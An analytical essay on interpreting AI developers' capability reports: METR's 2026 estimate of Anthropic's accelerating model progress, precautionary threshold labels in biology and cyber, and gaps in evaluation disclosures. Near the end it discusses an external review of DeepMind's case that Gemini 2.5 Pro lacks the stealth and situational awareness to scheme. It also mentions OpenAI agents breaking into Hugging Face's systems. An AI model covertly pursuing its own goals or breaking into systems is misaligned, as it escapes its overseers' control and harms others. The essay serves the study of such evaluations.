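A single forecast isn't enough to judge how well someone updates. Analysts need recorded probabilities on many questions, preferably from a panel. The panel's median cancels some individual quirks, but it won't remove an error that the members share because they all read the same published results.

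### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, giving outsiders a large amount of partial evidence at once. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

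METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

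That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Suppose a reader had expected a factor of 1.25, with a 68% probability that it lay between 1.0 and 1.56. If she weights her prior and the index result by their precision on a logarithmic scale, her estimate rises to about 1.65. If she instead treats the range from 1.1 to 2.9 as the 95% interval, it rises to about 1.5. In both cases, she should move substantially toward METR's figure without adopting it outright.

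METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, again with substantial uncertainty. If the effects of the causes are additive, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, according to the news site Infobae. People had put little effort into their answers, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

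### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Much of the reporting mechanism was therefore public, which is unusual. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, along with Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

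The missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. METR said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but also that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The omissions matter most for forecasts, because readers can't tell what changed METR's understanding or whether it might change again.

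Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help others go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV reports some internal disagreement among its staff. METR's estimate of about two already takes the hidden evidence into account, so a reader who starts from that estimate and raises it because of the redactions would be counting that evidence twice. The redactions should instead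 make her less confident, since she has to rely on METR's judgement.

### Should anyone have been surprised?

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that many people moved toward shorter timelines after the study. He made only minor updates, toward faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made the major ones. He was surprised that others were surprised, including the METR team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

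Several earlier publications support Mowshowitz. Six weeks before the study, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of 1.5 or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 later gave 1.7. A reader who had accepted 1.7 needed to raise her estimate by only 12% to reach METR's 1.9. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with him.

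Outsiders who tracked only public models had a better excuse for thinking that one model, Mythos, was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, because their data could support it. That view became hard to defend only after METR added unreleased models. These included the newest and strongest models, so their absence from the public record was not random.

Mowshowitz argues more broadly that people inside the companies had been warning for months that their private information was alarming, and that anyone who could predict alarming evidence should have updated before seeing it. This follows from the principle that correct posteriors must average to the prior, and it is sound for readers who believed the warnings.

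Readers who distrusted the warnings could wait for METR's study without being inconsistent. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which might lead a company to advertise rapid progress whether or not it was real. Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability to a large acceleration. She thinks Anthropic would claim one with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not, so the claim raises her probability only to 27%. If she thinks METR would reach its conclusion with probability 0.8 if the acceleration were real and 0.1 if it were not, the study then raises her probability to 75%. Waiting until then to make a large update was not a mistake, provided her figures for Anthropic were reasonable. However, the 0.1 may be too low, because METR worked from Anthropic's own data and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information from it.

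Anthropic's public statements had also erred toward understatement. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A reader who assumed that the company always exaggerates would have adjusted the report's claims in the wrong direction.

Public reactions can show which arguments people find persuasive, but they are poor evidence of how well people update. Commenters are self-selected, and most never recorded a probability beforehand, so nobody can check whether they expected the result. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more useful because it specifies an update in advance. It says AI was very unlikely to be as valuable to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times faster, but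 commits its author to radically shorter timelines if they come to believe that it is. METR's twofold figure doesn't settle whether AI is that valuable, because it measures how fast models improve, which also depends on computing power. Staff could be working much more than twice as fast while the models improve only twice as fast.

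## What threshold labels in developers' reports tell a reader

A threshold label reflects a decision as well as an estimate. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, requires the company to apply the corresponding safeguards when it treats a model as "High" in some field. A developer can therefore have good reason to use the label for a model that probably lacks the capability.

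### When a precautionary label makes sense

Suppose a developer thinks its model has a dangerous capability with probability *p*. Safeguards cost *C*, and releasing a capable model without them would do harm *L*. If the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth their cost when:

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the cutoff is 5%. A developer following this rule would treat a model as High at a probability of 6%, even though it would believe that the model very probably isn't High.

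For example, a developer might give ten models well-calibrated probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 95%. The six above the cutoff get the label and average 42%, while the other four average 2.5%. A reader who knows only that a model has the label could start from 42%. But if the developer's models improve in small steps, the first one to get the label is probably just over the cutoff, and 6% would be a better guess.

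Outsiders rarely know the cutoff behind a label. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only what companies have published, so a company could have a clear internal cutoff and still score badly, but that cutoff wouldn't help an outside reader predict its labels.

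### OpenAI's biology findings in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that its reasoning model o3 did not reach High in any category. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of this level and that it expected them to cross it soon. It also described its test results as a lower bound on what the models could do.

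These statements are hard to reconcile with a cutoff as low as 5%. If a lower bound on a model's capability is close to the threshold, the true capability has a substantial chance of being above it. OpenAI probably either wanted positive evidence before using the label or had a much higher cutoff. A reader in April should have taken "not High" to mean "not shown to be High".

A month later, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the level of help with weapons that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. OpenAI took the same approach in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) gave the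 reasoning behind the cutoff without the numbers, saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous.

The test results had changed much less than the label:

| Biology test | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models | Average 40% |
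| Errors in laboratory protocols | 43%, later revised to below 42% | Best of the models, but below 42% | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63–80% | 63–80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% |
| World-Class Biology, ten selected questions | 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct | Not given |

The clearest improvement was on the last test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. A model with o3's 15% success rate on every question would get four or more of the ten right about 5% of the time, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. A model of equal ability with different weaknesses would also have beaten o3 on these questions.

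OpenAI explained that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model over the threshold. This reasoning avoids the mistake of the coarse updater in the previous section, who ignores a series of small results. OpenAI also seems to have changed its rule, so the change of label doesn't measure how much the models improved between April and July. A reader who had given o3 a 20% probability of being High might have given ChatGPT agent 30%, but the label alone didn't justify a jump to 80%.

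OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary label in almost the same words. Once a developer has labelled one model, it will almost automatically label a stronger successor. A reader therefore learned very little new about gpt-5-thinking from the second label.

### Astra, from hedge to designation

With Astra, OpenAI moved from a hedge to a firm finding in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, citing expert assessments and preliminary tests from the previous few days. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

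- It can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical, so the hedge was not a stock phrase that it attached to every model. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and companies have less reason to exaggerate when doing so disrupts their own work. But its agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it had a reason to look careful, and warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

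Suppose a reader thought there was a 10% chance that Astra was Critical. If she thought OpenAI had a 90% chance of publishing this hedge for a Critical model and a 30% chance for a lesser one, she should have raised her estimate to 25%. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. This was probably the evidence behind the hedge, so she had little reason to change her estimate again.

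On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and described some of its tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found more unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

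If the reader thought OpenAI had a 0.8 probability of designating a hedged model that was Critical and a 0.1 probability of designating one that wasn't, she should have raised her probability that Astra was Critical from 25% to 73%. She could be more confident of the narrower claim that Astra had broken into the systems OpenAI described. The first condition requires success against "many" critical systems at all severity levels, and the published examples cover only one browser, one operating system and V8. For the rest, she had to rely on OpenAI's account of its investigation.

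The designation also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release and to limit access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI repeated the designation in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September, but this repetition doesn't count as a second confirmation.

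### What one confirmed hedge shows

OpenAI's hedge about Astra was justified, at least by the company's own later judgement, but this doesn't show that its next hedge will be justified too. In the three-level example, a High model receives the hedge whatever *q* is, so learning that a hedged model was High gives the reader no information about how often the developer hedges about Moderate models. If the hedge had led her to raise her estimate of *q*, she should return to her original estimate. She would learn more about *q* from a hedged model that proved to be Moderate, or from a Moderate model that the developer released without a hedge.

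The confirmation might raise her estimate of how common Critical models are, which would make the next hedge more worrying. But OpenAI issued both the hedge and the confirmation. It had also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and then resumed smaller-scale work, so the confirmation may apply to a later version of the model.

Hedges about cyber capability are also unusually easy to confirm, because a working exploit is direct proof. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test of whether a novice could make a biological weapon, and OpenAI extended its precautionary biology label to gpt-5-thinking without settling whether the label was accurate for that model or the earlier one. A list of confirmed hedges will therefore overrepresent fields where success is easy to demonstrate, and a developer's record on cyber hedges may not be a good guide to its biology hedges.

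### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 findings

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold (known weapons) but not CB-2 (novel ones). This was one of a series of such findings. An outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed". In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

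Anthropic then treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the same CB-1 label and protections. The newer Mythos 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz asked about its CB-2 trigger, which was not stated.

The warning about Mythos 5 is more informative than the model's label because it places the model near the top of a wide band. A reader who recorded only the labels would have seen no change from one model to the next.

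The finding's two halves also need different kinds of evidence. Anthropic can treat a model as CB-1 as a precaution, because that means applying safeguards. Concluding that the model is not CB-2 exempts it from stronger safeguards, so that conclusion needs evidence that the model lacks CB-2 capability. MCNAIR, reviewing the decision on Mythos 5.1, found that most of this evidence came from red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. People can run only a limited number of these tests, so low statistical power is a likely problem. Readers would also need to know how well a model with CB-2 capability would have done with the same testers.

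A developer can change the definition of a threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records Anthropic's change to CB-2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for dangerous capabilities. The old wording focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The new wording sounds more demanding, though Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

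If the new definition of CB-2 is stricter than the old one, "not CB-2" is now a weaker statement. Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 30% probability of meeting the old definition and a 15% probability of meeting the new one, and that any model meeting the new definition also meets the old one. If she learns that the model doesn't meet the new definition, her probability that it meets the old one falls only to 18%. Under the old definition, "not CB-2" would have lowered that probability to zero, if she trusted the finding completely.

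Anthropic has also cleared models by comparing them with stronger ones. For example, it concluded that Sonnet 5 was below its threshold for automated AI research because Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument works only if Mythos 5 is also below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticised an earlier comparison for this reason. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4 in biology. But it had been unable to clear Opus 4, so Sonnet 4 could have been weaker and still dangerous.

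### Verdicts without a pass mark

Stein-Perlman complains more broadly that companies publish scores and a verdict without explaining how they got from one to the other. He argued that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests, and that OpenAI never explained why this didn't indicate a dangerous capability. This is slightly too strong, because o3 scored below the expert consensus on both tests that had a consensus baseline. But OpenAI also didn't say whether the relevant comparison was the consensus or the typical expert.

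Stein-Perlman found the same problem in cybersecurity. OpenAI cleared o3 partly because the model could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI had not said what percentage would be sufficient. Given 12 attempts at each challenge, o3 had solved 59%, and he notes that OpenAI's earlier Deep Research system had solved 70%.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They scored the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and then settled differences with the third author. The companies could comment before publication.

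Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what results would have overturned the conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed, so typical reports were probably worse.

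The missing information can change how readers interpret a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human results, the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

That difference in format also affected the report on o3. OpenAI asked for a single correct answer to each virology question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later asked the models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may have hidden the improvement.

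Scoring rules can matter even more. Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to how people use a model when they can discard bad answers.

Even an explicit rule can also provide little evidence about a model's capabilities. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly saturated Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company relied on a staff survey. The model would stay below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't replace a junior researcher and most thought it sped up work less than threefold. Critics objected that the rule could keep the model below the threshold even if a quarter of the staff thought it could do a junior researcher's job.

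Suppose that 4 of 16 respondents say the model has the capability. If each respondent independently had a 40% chance of saying so about a model that has it and a 10% chance about one that doesn't, this result would roughly double the odds that the model has it. The rule would still clear the model. But if the 40% were 50% and the 10% stayed the same, the same result would roughly halve the odds. Readers therefore need to know how many respondents said yes, not only that a majority said no, and they need some idea of how well the respondents know the model.

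### Why developers publish coarse results

Developers have some good reasons for leaving details out. OpenAI withheld the specific attacks from its testing of ChatGPT agent to avoid giving attackers a roadmap. Publishing test questions can also spoil a benchmark, because later models may be trained on them. Reed and colleagues accept both concerns, but suggest publishing one example question, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. STREAM gives developers credit for sensitive details they withhold if a third party confirms them. Anthropic also gave commercial reasons for its redactions to METR's study.

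None of these reasons obviously prevents a developer from stating what score would have changed its mind. A better reason for not doing so is that no single score decides the matter, especially once a model passes nearly every test, as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic assessed that model under a revised policy. According to *Section 2*, the policy put less weight on tests that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also introduced regular Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's models.

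Readers can learn more from an overall assessment than from a pass or fail, but it gives them less to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments when revising their policies, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes and reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* did better than its 2025 reports at both informing readers and giving them something to hold the company to. It printed the Critical definition beside examples of what the model had done, so readers could see how much of the definition the examples covered.

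### Weighing the evidence formally

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tried to judge how strongly Google DeepMind's test results supported its conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Google DeepMind based that conclusion on the model's poor results in tests of stealth and of situational awareness, meaning the model's understanding of its own circumstances.

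Two of the reviewers applied confirmation theory, which, like the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. They considered how well the tests represented the capability, how clearly the model had failed them, and how far the failures would carry over to real use. They graded the support on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

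They chose not to express this support as likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they considered its outputs "not directly useful".

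Suppose, for example, that the tests raise the probability of the narrow claim from 50% to 90%, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the broad claim is 60% probable when the narrow one is true and 20% probable when it is false, the broad claim rises only from 40% to 56%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If it were only 30% probable when the narrow one is true, it would rise from 25% to 29%. The result depends mostly on how far success or failure in the tests carries over to deployment, which the test scores don't measure.

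### Publishing an estimate beside the boundary

Any single label will be too coarse for some readers. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a report must keep the level of detail that later conclusions will need. For threshold labels, one way to do this is to publish a continuous estimate, with its uncertainty, beside any pass/fail boundary.

Suppose a developer with a 5% cutoff treats a model as High because the developer puts the probability at 12%. A regulator who thinks the harm would be 100 times the cost of safeguards has a cutoff of 1%, and a customer who thinks it would be five times the cost has a cutoff of 20%. If the developer publishes the 12% and both accept it, the regulator will want safeguards and the customer won't. The customer can't work this out from the label alone, because the developer would use the same label for any probability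 from 5% to 100%.

A single estimate can also be too coarse. OpenAI's long-form biology test covers five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. A model that scores 60% at every stage has the same average as one that scores 100% at three stages and zero at two. The second model gives no help at two stages, so a novice who needed help with all five would get stuck. A reader concerned with novices would need the score for each stage.

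Estimates have their own problems. A developer that can't say how test scores translate into real-world help has no sound basis for choosing 12% over 6%, and a precise figure could hide that uncertainty. Such a developer should publish a wide range and explain why it is wide. An estimate would also reflect the developer's prior, so outsiders would still want the underlying scores or a likelihood ratio. A company could also slant its estimates, just as it could slant its labels.

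A probability is easier to check against later results than "cannot rule out", which is compatible with any probability above zero and so can't be proved wrong by any outcome. If a developer gave each of ten models a 5% probability of being Critical and later testing showed that four of them were, readers would have reason to distrust its next 5% estimate.
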